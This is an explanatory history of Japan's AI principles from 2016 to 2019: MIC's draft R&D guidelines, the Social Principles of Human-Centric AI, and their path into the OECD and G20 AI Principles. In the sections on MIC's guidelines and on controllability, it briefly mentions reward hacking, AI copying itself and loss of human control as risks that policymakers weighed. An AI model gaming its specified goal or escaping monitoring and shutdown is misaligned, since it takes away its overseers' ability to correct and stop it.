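# Japan's AI principles of 2019: the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI and the G20 AI Principles

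## How Japan came to propose international AI principles, 2016 to 2018

In March 2019 the Japanese government adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (the Social Principles), on how a society that uses AI ought to work, and in June it adopted a national AI strategy. Japan also chaired the G20 that year and steered the G20 AI Principles through the group, whose ministers and then leaders accepted them in June. Outside Japan people mostly remember the G20 text, because the leaders who welcomed it in Osaka included those of the United States, China and Russia, whose governments agree on little else about digital technology.

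The G20 was then a forum of nineteen large economies and the European Union. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and a different country takes the chair each year and largely sets the agenda. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in Paris, is a standing body with its own researchers. Its members also agree on policy standards, including privacy guidelines from 1980. In 2019 it had 36 member countries, all market economies and democracies, according to Audrey Plonk, its head of digital economy policy, who spoke at the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' yearly meeting on internet policy (transcript, *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). China and Russia are not members.

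The 2019 texts are all soft law, a term for principles, guidelines and declarations that guide conduct but that no court can enforce. A government that ignores them risks some embarrassment but faces no penalty. At the same session, Karine Perset, an OECD official, described her organisation's AI principles as non-binding but "a strong political commitment".

Japan's Cabinet Office coordinates policy across the ministries, including science policy. The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a council of ministers, adopted the Social Principles. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which oversees telecommunications and broadcasting, led the international work on AI principles from the start.

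The slogan behind all of this was Society 5.0, the government's name for a future society that uses AI, robotics and connected devices to meet social and economic needs. The cabinet introduced it in a five-year science plan in January 2016. (The first four societies were hunting, farming, industrial and information societies.) An expert panel convened by MIC, the Conference toward AI Network Society, repeated the official definition in its draft annual report, *報告書２０１７（案）* (2017), in which Japan would join cyberspace closely to the physical world, give people goods and services fitted to their needs whatever their region, age, sex or language, and so pursue both economic growth and solutions to social problems. A separate Cabinet Office panel spent 2016 examining how AI might affect such a society. University Journal Online reported that the panel was worried about services that manipulate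 people's emotions and beliefs without their knowledge. The Cabinet Office returned to such questions in 2018, when it convened the council that drafted the Social Principles.

### The proposal at Takamatsu

Japan chaired the G7 in 2016. On 29 and 30 April, Sanae Takaichi, then minister for internal affairs and communications and prime minister from 2025, hosted the group's ministers for information and communications technology in Takamatsu. It was their first such meeting in 21 years.

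Two weeks earlier an MIC study group had published an interim report with eight principles for AI research and development. The first press accounts made the plan sound stern. The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016), a report from Tokyo in a Thai newspaper, described international rules with which developers "will have to comply". What the ministers received was milder. On a single sheet, MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, the ministry suggested that countries begin to discuss an international guideline, with the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as the reference, which people doing AI research would take into account. It listed these principles:

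- transparency: people can explain and verify how an AI network system behaves
- user assistance: the system helps its users and gives them suitable opportunities to choose
- controllability: humans can control the system
- security: the system is robust and dependable
- safety: it does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties
- privacy: it does not infringe the privacy of users and third parties
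- ethics: researchers respect human dignity and individual autonomy
- accountability: researchers and developers answer to users and others with a stake

MIC explained what it meant by some of these principles a year later, in its draft replies to public comments, *報告書２０１７（案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方*. User assistance covered timely information for users' decisions, an easy-to-use interface, design that vulnerable people can use, and "nudges" that offer a choice at the right moment. For controllability, developers would first assess how a system might depart from their intentions. They would then arrange for people, or another trustworthy AI, to monitor the system, and for a way to stop, disconnect or repair it. One of the risks MIC had in mind was reward hacking, in which a system achieves its goal as literally specified, but through behaviour its developers never wanted. Under the ethics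 principle, which extended to weapons, developers should take account of international human rights and humanitarian law.

At the closing press conference, Takaichi said that the G7 should lead the development of AI principles together with the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications (MIC, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference*, 2016). The British, European Union, Italian, American and German delegates spoke next about internet access, data flows and connected devices, and none of them mentioned AI. Tsuchiya, an MIC official, later wrote in *Towards AI Network Society* (2018) that the participating countries had agreed to Takaichi's proposal for a "non-regulatory and non-binding" framework. The press conference suggests, however, that AI principles mattered much more to Japan than to the other participants.

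### Why a shared text, and why a soft one

As a telecommunications ministry, MIC naturally started its reasoning from networks. The Conference toward AI Network Society outlined a progression in which AI systems first connect to the internet but work alone, and later cooperate with one another over the network. Some then connect to human brains and bodies through sensors and actuators (the parts that turn a signal into movement), and eventually people and AI networks coexist throughout society. Unlike a fault in an isolated machine, which stays mostly contained, a fault in a connected one can spread at once to other systems and countries.

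In one of the scenarios the Conference worked through, AI systems share information after a disaster to direct rescuers and supplies. Some systems might request too much for their own users and so disrupt the allocation for everyone. False rumours might influence the decisions. People who do not use AI might get lower priority for rescue or be left out entirely.

The Conference's guidelines covered any AI system that can connect to a network, because the effects of such systems cross borders quickly. They left out work inside a closed laboratory or a secure sandbox (an isolated testing environment). Makiko Yamada, an MIC vice-minister who had worked on the Takamatsu meeting, gave the same reason at the Internet Governance Forum in 2019. She said that interconnection multiplies the impact of AI, so countries should have a shared instrument to consult when they make policy.

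This is a fairly strong argument for a common text, but a weaker one for a non-binding text, since governments have often answered cross-border harm with treaties. The case for a non-binding text rested on other grounds, which Tsuchiya listed among the draft's "basic philosophies": neutrality between technologies, no excessive burden on developers, and freedom to revise the text as AI changed. Experts also disagreed about where the technology was going, which makes it hard to write a rule that courts should still apply in ten years.

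National interest was also a factor. The Conference presented Japan as an ageing country that could use AI on its own problems and offer the world what it learned. The Council on Competitiveness-Nippon, a business group, argued more bluntly in a February 2017 report, which the Conference summarised, that Japan should lead the international debate so that standards and institutions would converge on a form that suited Japanese needs. The MIC official who ran the Conference's secretariat had been an observer and adviser on the Council's project, so MIC knew of this argument, though that doesn't show it shared the motive.

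### From eight principles to nine

In October 2016 MIC enlarged its study group into the Conference toward AI Network Society, chaired by Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo. Its members, listed in MIC (2017), included professors and a national federation of women's groups. Industry was also represented before it submitted any comments, by the heads of Hitachi and Microsoft Japan, the chairman of Fujitsu and a policy director from Google.

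The Conference consulted the public over the new year, and in March 2017 MIC held a two-day forum in Tokyo. Officials from the United States, Italy, Germany, France and the European Union attended, as did the OECD and two non-profits that work on AI, the Partnership on AI and the Future of Life Institute. According to the Conference, participants broadly agreed that soft law was the right approach. On 28 July, MIC published the final report with its *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). The report included the Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions.

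The draft had nine principles. The new one was collaboration, meaning that developers should pay attention to whether their systems can connect and work with others. It was listed first, as the only principle mainly about increasing the benefits of AI. Transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy and ethics came next, as principles about reducing risk. User assistance and accountability came last, as ways to gain users' acceptance.

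The 2017 version also used weaker verbs, a change that is easier to miss but probably mattered more. In 2016 MIC had written of "ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans". According to Tsuchiya, the 2017 version said developers should "pay attention to the controllability of AI systems". The security principle likewise changed from ensuring robustness and dependability to paying attention to security. Developers no longer had to accomplish accountability, only to "make efforts" towards it. The safety principle now covered property as well as life and body, though only for harm done through actuators or other devices.

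The Conference also defined AI, which MIC had at first preferred to leave undefined. The definition covered software that changes its own outputs or program as it learns, and any system containing such software. The Conference based the definition on learning because a system that keeps changing after release can develop risks that its developers could neither foresee nor prevent. For the same reason, it proposed separate guidelines for the people and companies that use AI, but left those for later.

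### What the critics said

Much of the softening followed complaints. MIC published the main comments from the first consultation, with its answers but without the commenters' names, in *整理した論点に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方*. Several commenters worried about discouraging development. The consultation paper had suggested that an independent body could assess AI systems against the principles, using information that developers volunteered, and certify them. One commenter objected that this could discourage developers and hold back AI. MIC deleted the idea, saying that readers might mistake it for compulsory public certification. Another commenter warned that developers who made only the AI software could not guarantee control, security or safety, and MIC changed the principles to apply to the whole system.

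The sharpest comment called the controllability principle unrealistic because nobody knew for certain that people could stop an AI safely. The commenter thought it would be better to write a principle about which risks society is prepared to accept. MIC replied that the principles were not standards to meet, and that developers should attend to control as far as the technology allowed and be open about the limits. This answers the objection, but it also means that a developer could release a system it could not reliably stop and still be within the guidelines, provided it said so.

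MIC was much less willing to change the scope. One commenter on the draft report argued that general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can handle many kinds of task as a person can, was far in the future, and that including it now would restrict the freedom of research. MIC kept it in, answering that experts disagreed about the timing, that no clear line separated specialised from general AI, and that the leading discussions abroad covered both. It added only a sentence inviting further debate on the definition. It also refused to exempt researchers as a class, because research and development so often overlap.

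By contrast, one commenter wanted strict rules that AI must remain a tool, must not carry weapons and must not copy itself. MIC added no bans and pointed to its notes on humanitarian law and on loss of control, which covered self-copying.

Other governments do not seem to have objected in public, but the G7 had not adopted the text or any other AI principles by the time its ministers met in Turin in September 2017, seventeen months after the Takamatsu meeting. In Turin, the ministers endorsed a "vision of human-centric A.I.", close to MIC's language about a human-centred society. In an annex, which Tsuchiya quotes, they credited the Takamatsu meeting with starting the debate and cited MIC's guidelines as an example of it. They then recognised "the need for further information sharing and discussion".

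### The OECD takes up the drafting

Japan had also been presenting its work to the OECD. Two members of the Conference described its work at an OECD forum on AI in November 2016, and in May 2017 MIC reported the results of its Tokyo forum to the OECD committee on the digital economy. On 26 and 27 October 2017 the OECD and MIC held a conference in Paris, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", which by Yamada's count drew more than 300 experts and policymakers. Speakers discussed jobs, skills, scientific discovery and the state of machine learning. According to the OECD's published summary, *AI*, they broadly agreed that AI was developing so quickly that it needed national and international policy frameworks.

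That December, MIC also supported a session with the same title at the Internet Governance Forum. MIC's vice-minister for policy coordination, Masahiko Tominaga, told the audience that countries needed to hold international discussions about opaque systems and loss of control, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE* (2018).

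Sources differ on Japan's part in what followed. Japanese officials start the history at Takamatsu, as Iida (2024) does in *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI*. The history in the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) starts with the November 2016 forum and omits Takamatsu. However, Perset told the Internet Governance Forum that the OECD's work on AI began after the 2016 G7 meeting, that Japan had encouraged the OECD to study AI and hold events, and that those events produced a fairly broad consensus on the need for high-level principles. A Japanese official chaired her panel, so she was probably being somewhat courteous, but she was describing her own organisation's work, and the dates are consistent with her account.

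By 2017, the White House, the European Parliament, the engineers' association IEEE and the Future of Life Institute had all published on the ethics or governance of AI, and the Conference surveyed all of their work in its report. Japan, an OECD member, had a draft ready and was willing to help organise the meetings. The OECD might well have agreed on principles without Japan, but probably later.

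In May 2018 the OECD's digital economy committee agreed to form an expert group to work out the scope of a set of AI principles, with a draft Recommendation to follow in 2019.

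## The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, March 2019

In May 2018, the same month the OECD committee agreed to form its expert group, a Japanese council began writing AI principles for society as a whole. The Cabinet Office and five ministries had founded the council on 25 April. Under its founding rules, *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議 運営要綱* (2018), the government would offer the principles to the G7 and the OECD. The members were to draw on three Japanese texts: MIC's draft guidelines, the ethics guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, and principles for using AI that Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, had not yet finished.

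Osamu Sudoh, who chaired MIC's Conference toward AI Network Society, also chaired this council. His vice-chair, Hiroaki Kitano, ran Sony Computer Science Laboratories and led the Keidanren task force, so between them they were already in charge of two of the three texts. An appendix to the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2019) lists 25 members, none from a trade union or consumer organisation. Eleven held posts at companies such as Toyota, Hitachi, NEC and Yahoo Japan. Six were academics and four came from public research institutes. The other four came from a law firm, the Japan Medical Association, a deep learning association and a group that studies technology for older people.

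Much of the first session was about Japan falling behind in AI. Kitano compared the country's position to that of a football team 5–0 down away from home, and said ethical principles would achieve little if Japanese firms ended up on American or Chinese platforms, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018). Yutaka Matsuo, chairman of the Japan Deep Learning Association, agreed that Japan had to win in industry first. Koichi Hori, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, thought the council need not dwell on winning, since it was writing for an international audience and could ask what humanity needed. Kazuto Ataka of Yahoo Japan suggested a ban in principle on AI weapons. He also suggested banning the exchange of advanced technical material in languages other than English, because the newest Chinese work was available only in Chinese. The council adopted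 neither idea.

It met eight times between May and December 2018. *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision of Social Principles* (Maruyama, 2023) quantitatively analyzes the text of the minutes from those meetings, examining the topics of each to trace how the principles' text developed. The study does not cover the final meeting in February 2019, when the members made some of their most revealing choices.

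Eight individuals and ten organisations sent 115 comments during the public consultation from 15 January to 14 February. The Cabinet Office summarised them, with draft replies, in *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則（案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する対応（案）* (2019). The government also moved the drafting council under the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, so that the principles would count as the view of the whole government. On 28 February the members went through the proposed changes one by one and left the rest to be handled by email (*人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議議事録*, 2019). The ministers adopted the text on 29 March, the date given in MIC's comparison table of AI guidelines.

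### A text about everything

The council declined to define AI. It quoted a European and an American definition, found both vague, and said that vagueness had helped research. It applied its principles to "highly complex information systems in general".

That wording goes back to Preferred Networks, a deep learning company whose fellow Hiroshi Maruyama sat on the council (he is not the author of the 2023 study). In an opinion for the first session, *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018), the company separated three things called AI: a hypothetical general intelligence, information systems of any kind, and systems built with statistical machine learning. It pointed out that MIC's definition, software that changes its own outputs as it learns, also covers the program that converts typed Japanese syllables into characters and reorders its suggestions by past use. The company argued that if the council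 meant anything that broad, it should openly write principles for information systems.

Three comments from companies and industry bodies, one from a research institute on information law and one from an individual called the definition too broad. The institute pointed out that "strengthen through AI" now had to mean "strengthen through highly complex information systems", which made no sense. The council kept its wording. Hiroshi Nakagawa, of the research institute RIKEN, explained that nobody knew how AI would develop, so a wide definition would last longer. Kitano added that almost every advanced system would soon include AI. He was probably right, but a company cannot tell from the text whether its payroll software falls under the definition.

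The council set out three values before listing the principles. The first is dignity: people should use AI as a tool, and should not become too dependent on it or let others use it to control their behaviour. The second is diversity and inclusion, meaning that people of different backgrounds can pursue their own well-being. The third is sustainability, which covers social inequality as well as climate change. Haruo Takeda of Hitachi, a council member, was uneasy about the phrase "human-centric". At a UNESCO forum in Morocco in December 2018, he said that some people blamed human-centredness for environmental damage and that he preferred "human-oriented".

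The AI-Ready Society is the council's name for a society that has made the changes it needs in order to benefit from AI. The changes fall into five areas, which the council called equally important after a comment from Intel:

- human potential: people understand what AI does well and badly, and can recognise bias that comes from statistics, from social conditions or from malice
- social systems: health care, finance, transport and other services can adapt, and can exchange data with one another
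- industrial structures: work is flexible, companies compete fairly and start-ups find investment
- innovation systems: universities, companies and the public work together, with data in a form that AI can analyse
- governance: government, industry and the public keep rules and goals up to date, and listen to people who struggle to make themselves heard

Kitano's task force was already using the phrase "AI-Ready" in May 2018. On 19 February 2019, nine days before the council's last meeting, the federation Keidanren published its own *AI Utilization Strategy* (2019). It had five principles: use AI to achieve Society 5.0 and the United Nations' development goals, use it for diversity and inclusion, make society and companies AI-ready, develop AI of trusted quality, and promote understanding of it. Keidanren also graded companies on five levels. Kitano told the council that a company at the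 lowest level does not understand AI and leaves its systems to contractors, while at the highest level everyone understands mathematics, data and AI. He said the task force had started from AI's uses because a discussion that starts from privacy and other harms tends to end with people deciding not to use AI.

### The seven principles

The most concrete demand under each of the seven principles is roughly this:

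- human-centric: AI must not infringe rights under the constitution or international standards, and people must decide for themselves how to use it
- education and literacy: everyone gets the chance to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science, including working adults and the elderly
- privacy: people have a substantial say in how AI systems handle their personal data
- security: society must not depend on one type of AI or a few
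- fair competition: no dominant country or company may use its position to collect data unfairly
- fairness, accountability and transparency: people get suitable explanations of when AI is in use, how it obtains and uses data, and what makes its results sound
- innovation: the government must reform regulations that hold AI back

The council wrote the seven principles for society, "especially state legislative and administrative bodies", whereas MIC had written its lists for developers. This explains why education is the second principle and why no single developer could meet some of the demands.

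The rule against depending on a few types of AI is an example. When an industry association and an individual asked why it was included, the Cabinet Office answered that variety would help society withstand attacks and accidents. If most hospitals used the same diagnostic model, for instance, one flaw could cause misdiagnoses at all of them at once, which a health ministry might be able to prevent but a developer could not.

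The competition principle applies to countries as well as companies. The council wrote that even if AI resources are concentrated in one country, that country must not use its position to collect data unfairly or infringe sovereignty. It named no country, but at the first session Matsuo had described Japan as a small country between two giants, the United States and China. The electronics industry association JEITA had complained that the draft seemed to oppose concentration itself, and the council changed the wording so that the principle opposed only the abuse of a dominant position.

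The innovation principle is odder, since it mostly lists things that help AI grow: international research, shared computing, cross-border data, and deregulation. Regulatory reform is the clearest task for the government in the seven principles. The council's secretariat noted that the European Union's draft ethics guidelines of December 2018 had no principle on innovation or fair competition, and suggested that Japan could present both as its own contribution.

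The document turns to developers and businesses only in section 4.2, which follows the seven principles and is two short paragraphs long. They should write their own rules, in line with the document's values and principles, and follow them. Countries should reach a consensus on such rules in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework", the phrase Japan had used since Takamatsu. The section does not make anyone responsible for checking whether a company's rules are good or whether the company follows them. Some companies were already writing their own rules. Fujitsu announced a group-wide AI commitment in March 2019, drawn up with AI4People, a European expert forum. In February 2026 JEITA published a collection of its members' AI ethics efforts, *会員企業によるAI倫理に関する取組*.

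### Screening a job applicant

A company might buy a system that ranks job applicants by comparing them with people it hired in the past. Nikkei's *Japan to hold companies accountable for AI decisions*, a report on the draft, mentioned the fear that a system used in hiring might weigh gender or ethnicity without the employer knowing.

Under the principles, the system must not discriminate without justification by race, gender, nationality, age, political belief or religion. The company should tell applicants that it uses AI, where the data come from and what it has done to check the results. Its managers should know that prejudice in past hiring decisions can affect the ranking. If the system can infer applicants' political views from their online behaviour, the company should handle that information with particular care. If every large employer bought the same system, one error could shut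 a person out of a whole industry. The security principle arguably forbids this kind of dependence on a single system.

The council did not say how to measure fairness, however. A system can recommend men and women at equal rates or be equally accurate for each group, but it usually cannot do both when the groups differ in the data. It is also unclear whether an applicant can learn why the company rejected her, or only how the system works in general. Responsibility lies with "appropriate stakeholders", who might be the employer, the vendor or both, depending on the problem. The information law institute objected that the words "under AI's design concept" in the fairness principle would put too much blame on developers, but the Cabinet Office replied that it had chosen those words to avoid this.

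The largest gap in the principles is the lack of a provision for human review, which the council left out deliberately. JEITA had suggested leaving room for people to intervene in automated systems, and the secretariat drafted a clause on this. At the last meeting, Nakagawa contrasted the clause with Japanese thinking. He said Europeans still believed that humans could fully control AI as a tool, and their data protection law let people refuse to be bound by automated profiling, whereas the council wanted people and AI to work together. Hori mentioned research on avoiding aircraft collisions, in which AI often did better than people. Kitano argued that requiring human intervention in a system of proven quality would mean accepting worse results, and even deaths. The members removed the clause.

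This argument is good for aircraft but poor for hiring, where there is no agreed test of a correct decision and so no proven quality that a human could make worse. At the same meeting, Nakagawa pointed out that companies were starting to use AI in recruitment and said the council should keep this in mind, but the final text does not mention recruitment. In late 2019, the personnel magazine *Works* found that serious debate on rules for AI in personnel decisions had not yet begun.

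### The critics and the case for flexibility

The software industry mostly supported the principles but wanted them looser. BSA, a trade association of software companies, asked the council to state that not all AI increases the risk to personal data, and the council did. BSA also wanted data to move freely across borders. The council added a phrase about this, although Nakagawa warned that Japanese law did not allow free transfer of personal data to countries with weaker protection.

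BSA had less success elsewhere. It called the demand for suitable explanations too prescriptive, and proposed that companies merely assess what level of explanation was appropriate. The council kept the demand but let it vary with the application. BSA also disliked an unqualified statement that AI could not always cope with rare events or deliberate attacks. When the secretariat softened the sentence, Tomoyuki Higuchi, a statistician, objected that this weakened a warning against blind trust in AI, and Kitano agreed to restore the original sense. The secretariat had also added a promise, at BSA's request, that the government would open its own data, but the members rejected it as too sweeping. Industry seems to have had more influence through its seats on the council than through its comments.

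On enforcement, IBM Japan asked how anyone would identify the companies that offered trustworthy AI and what the state would do about the others. In its draft reply, the Cabinet Office left these questions to the national AI strategy, as it did with the issues in nine other draft replies.

Scholars have examined MIC's guidelines more closely than the Social Principles. Hatakeyama and Oiso (2023), in *AI 原則の国際的な潮流と日本のAI 原則の特質*, compared MIC's guidelines for developers and for users with eleven themes that a Council of Europe study had found in 116 documents. MIC's guidelines covered ten of them. But they gave consumers no right to object to a decision, while expecting them to inform themselves and act on quite technical information. On sustainability, Hatakeyama and Oiso found only an abstract optimism that AI would solve social problems, with nothing about the energy it consumes. They also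 cited the Council of Europe study's warning that agreement among AI principles may be only apparent, because the same word can cover different demands. They mention the Social Principles only in passing, but most of these points apply there too. The Social Principles offer people "open dialogue" about AI where necessary, but no right of appeal, and do not mention AI's energy use.

The drafters' defence was that AI was still changing. Hori told the first session that the council would have to keep revisiting its principles, since even the list of things only humans can do kept changing. The final text therefore allows for revision, though the Cabinet Office declined to set a timetable when the information law institute asked for one. The council was still meeting under Sudoh and Kitano in December 2022, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和4年度 第2回 人間中心のAI社会原則会議 議事要旨* (2022). *AI原則の体系化と今後のガバナンスの方向*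 (Ichikawa, 2020) treats AI principles as an early form of governance, on which governments go on to build concrete rules. On that view, the vagueness of the 2019 principles was tolerable as long as concrete rules followed.

Takehiro Ohya, a council member and legal philosopher at Keio University, doubted that soft law was the safe choice. At the first session, he argued for some light legislation in advance, because without it an unexpected accident could turn the public against the technology and lead to harsh rules that would be very hard to relax. He gave Japan's rules on drones as an example. The council did not take up his argument, though it should have appealed to the members who worried most about growth.

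### Controllability drops out

Controllability, which was on both of MIC's lists, is not among the seven principles, and the council's text does not discuss how people might lose control of advanced AI. But the members knew of the issue. At the first session, an MIC official presented the nine principles of 2017, including controllability, and a Cabinet Office official reported an earlier panel's concern that AI might become uncontrollable. In December 2018, the law firm Nishimura & Asahi, where one member was a partner, mentioned the same danger in a newsletter on the seven principles. In slides from March 2019, Nakagawa suggested that the people involved in AI might already be unable to fully understand what their systems were doing.

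Two remarks from the start of the work may explain the omission. Preferred Networks argued that general AI was still hypothetical, with no technical path to it in sight, and that discussions based on fiction distracted people from realistic risks. Ataka wanted the ethical part of the text to focus more on preventing misuse of AI than on preventing AI from running out of control.

Neither remark is a good reason to drop the principle. MIC's version had covered ordinary monitoring and shutdown, which matter as much for a warehouse robot as for a general intelligence. The council had chosen its broad definition because AI might develop in unforeseen ways, and the same reasoning would have favoured at least a sentence on control. One member of the public had proposed a separate principle against feedback loops, in which connected AI systems drive one another towards destructive behaviour. The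 Cabinet Office replied that the security principle already covered this. The final version of that principle calls for risk assessment, research and cybersecurity, but does not mention such loops or a way to stop them.

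## From the OECD text to the G20 AI Principles, and their use since

While the Japanese council was drafting the Social Principles, an OECD expert group was working on a text for governments in general. The group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, universities, trade unions, civil society and technical bodies. It met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019 and in Dubai that February. The OECD's digital economy committee turned the group's work into a draft and approved it in mid-March. Ministers adopted it on 22 May as the OECD Council's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence (the OECD Recommendation).

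The OECD expects states that sign up to a Recommendation, called Adherents, to do their best to carry it out. Adherents need not be OECD members. All 36 OECD members signed up at once, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to the OECD's press release of 22 May 2019. Six of the G20's nineteen countries did not sign up at that point: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

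The experts wrote for "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active part in an AI system's life cycle, including those who deploy or operate it. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system is an AI actor, and so is a police force that runs facial recognition. MIC's 2017 draft was only for developers. Carolyn N'Guyen of Microsoft, who sat on the expert group, told the Internet Governance Forum in November 2019 that this breadth made the OECD's process unique.

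Valeria Milanes, of an Argentine civil rights association, told the same session that civil society representatives had given the OECD a list of twelve guidelines. These included a ban on secret profiling and a requirement that an institution terminate its AI system once human control of it was no longer possible. The OECD put neither into the 2019 text.

### Winning over the non-members

Japan proposed AI principles in the G20's digital economy task force, which Yoichi Iida of MIC co-chaired. Science|Business' *Step by step, world leaders strive to find consensus on AI development* (2019), which drew on participants' accounts, reports that senior Japanese officials then travelled the world to gather support for the OECD's principles. Promoting the OECD's text rather than the Social Principles made sense because thirteen of the G20's nineteen member countries had already accepted the OECD's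 text or were about to.

The difficulty was with the other six, because an earlier draft described the G20 principles as "based on" the OECD's work. China, Russia and other countries outside the OECD did not want to appear to endorse its statement, so the negotiators changed the phrase to "drawn from".

The democracies among the members disagreed with each other. Science|Business called the United States and China an "odd couple" because both argued for economic growth and national autonomy. The European Union and Canada wanted more international coordination to protect privacy and social solidarity, and Japan acted as broker. A US State Department official said that the OECD was Washington's preferred venue for further work because it dealt with economics rather than security, and that no treaty was needed. Iida later thanked the Americans for their "very strong support" and said he had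 been impressed to reach agreement with the Chinese government too.

At Buenos Aires in 2018, G20 leaders had promised to continue work on AI but had not agreed on any principles. The trade and digital ministers met at Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June 2019. According to Iida's slides from the following month, many of them spoke about what AI could do for their economies, while developing countries worried that it would eliminate jobs and widen inequality. The ministers attached the G20 AI Principles to their statement as an annex. They also wrote that they shared the notion of a human-centred society that Japan was promoting as Society 5.0, which put the Japanese government's domestic slogan into a G20 text.

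### The ten points

The G20's annex of 9 June 2019 has two sections. The five principles in Section 1 are mostly for AI actors:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: everyone with a stake in AI works for good outcomes, such as less inequality and a protected natural environment
- human-centred values and fairness: AI actors respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as "capacity for human determination"
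- transparency and explainability: they tell people when they are dealing with AI, help those affected to understand an outcome, and give those it harms plain information with which to challenge it
- robustness, security and safety: systems work properly even under foreseeable misuse, and AI actors keep data and decisions traceable and manage risks at every stage
- accountability: AI actors answer for the proper working of their systems and for following the other principles, according to their roles

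Section 2 has five recommendations to governments:

- research: invest for the long term, including in open datasets that are representative and respect privacy
- digital ecosystem: develop infrastructure and safe ways of sharing data
- policy environment: allow trials of AI systems in controlled settings, and adapt regulations to encourage innovation and competition
- skills and jobs: train people, support workers who lose their jobs to AI, and spread the benefits fairly
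- international cooperation: work together on technical standards and on comparable measurements of AI

The G20 text goes further than Japan's own principles on human intervention and on contesting decisions. The Japanese council had removed its clause on human intervention on 28 February 2019, and its principles gave people no way to contest a decision. About two weeks later the OECD committee, on which Japan sat, approved a draft with both. Under the G20 text, a job applicant whom an AI system ranked too low should be able to learn the main factors and the logic behind the ranking and challenge it. But an employer has plenty of room to do less, because the information need only be "appropriate to the context", and human determination is only an example of a safeguard.

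### How far the two texts are identical

At the Internet Governance Forum, Karine Perset of the OECD said that G20 leaders had committed to "similar principles". Iida, who was chairing, corrected her, saying that they were "identical".

He was right about the ten points, which differ between the annex and the OECD text of May 2019 only in spelling and punctuation. For example, the G20 wrote "labor" for "labour" and used semicolons where the OECD used commas.

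The G20 left out everything in the OECD text that surrounds the ten points. It dropped the preamble, which refers to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and to existing laws on privacy and consumer protection. It also dropped the definitions, so the annex uses "AI actors" and "AI system" without explaining either. The G20 omitted the clauses in which the OECD Council recommends that Adherents "promote and implement" the principles and calls on AI actors to do the same, as well as the instruction for a committee to monitor what governments did and report within five years. Under the last of the ten points, governments should still gather evidence of progress, but the G20 has no permanent staff, so nobody is responsible for collecting or comparing that evidence.

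Iida's remark is therefore correct about the content, but a government that accepted only the annex committed to much less than an Adherent did.

### Support, take note, welcome

In the annex's opening line, the G20 "supports" the principles for AI actors but only "takes note of" the recommendations for governments. In diplomatic language, to take note of something is to acknowledge it without approving it.

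One reason may be that the last recommendation asks governments to work together in the OECD, among other places, which was awkward for countries outside it. It may also be that governments are generally readier to agree on what others should do. (They are AI actors too when they use AI themselves, but a reader of the annex would not know that, since the definition is missing.)

In their statement of 9 June 2019, the G20 ministers committed themselves to a human-centred approach to AI "guided by" the principles, which they called non-binding. The G20 leaders' Osaka declaration of 29 June 2019 no longer separates the principles' two sections. In it, the leaders "welcome the non-binding G20 AI Principles". "Welcome" is more favourable than "take note of" but weaker than "endorse", which the leaders used in the next paragraph for a set of principles on infrastructure. *The 2019 G20 Osaka Summit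 Commitments* (Warren, 2019) counts 143 commitments from the summit. It lists the human-centred approach as number 22 and puts the words welcoming the principles in square brackets, apparently as context rather than as part of the commitment.

The difference matters most to anyone who wants to hold a government to the recommendations. In an assessment of the summit, the international trade union bodies ITUC/TUAC (2019) called the principles "an important outcome to track" and complained that the leaders had not mentioned a fair transition for workers. They took comfort that the G20 AI Principles endorsed one, but the fair transition is in Section 2, so the ministers only took note of it.

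### What "democratic values" meant

Under the second principle, AI actors should respect "democratic values", the phrase that looks strangest in a text that China, Russia and Saudi Arabia accepted.

Five months after the G20 summit in Osaka, Robert Strayer, a US official responsible for international communications policy, told the Internet Governance Forum that the OECD principles were the work of more than two dozen democracies with shared values. He said authoritarian governments were taking a different path, and accused China of using facial recognition to pick out people to send to camps and of holding more than a million people there without due process. He also complimented Japan on the G20 principles, which China had accepted.

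Iida invited a Chinese speaker to comment from the floor. She said that her government had issued its own principles for responsible AI that year, listed ideas such as "reliable", "trustworthy" and "human-centric", and called them similar. She added that China also stressed development and wanted AI to reduce poverty. In the rough transcript that survives, she does not mention democracy or human rights.

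Strayer evidently thought the phrase described one kind of political system. The Chinese government calls its own system democratic, so it could accept the words without conceding anything. The principle also covers human rights, privacy and non-discrimination, so on a plain reading it rules out what Strayer described. But the G20 had no procedure for deciding whether a member had broken it, and Strayer did not accuse China of doing so. The governments most likely agreed because none of them expected the phrase to harm its interests.

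### A bland text or a common reference

Science|Business called the leaders' text "about as bland as a glass of milk". People who had attended the OECD's meetings disagreed about what they had meant by holding AI organisations "accountable". Some thought it could apply to a company that released faulty code. Others replied that the drafters would have written "liable" if they had wanted to make it easier to sue Google or Huawei. Rebecca Keiser of the US National Science Foundation welcomed the agreement but said that "the devil is in the details". A speaker from Singapore, which had already published a framework with detailed guidance for companies, told the Internet Governance Forum that such principles were important but insufficient.

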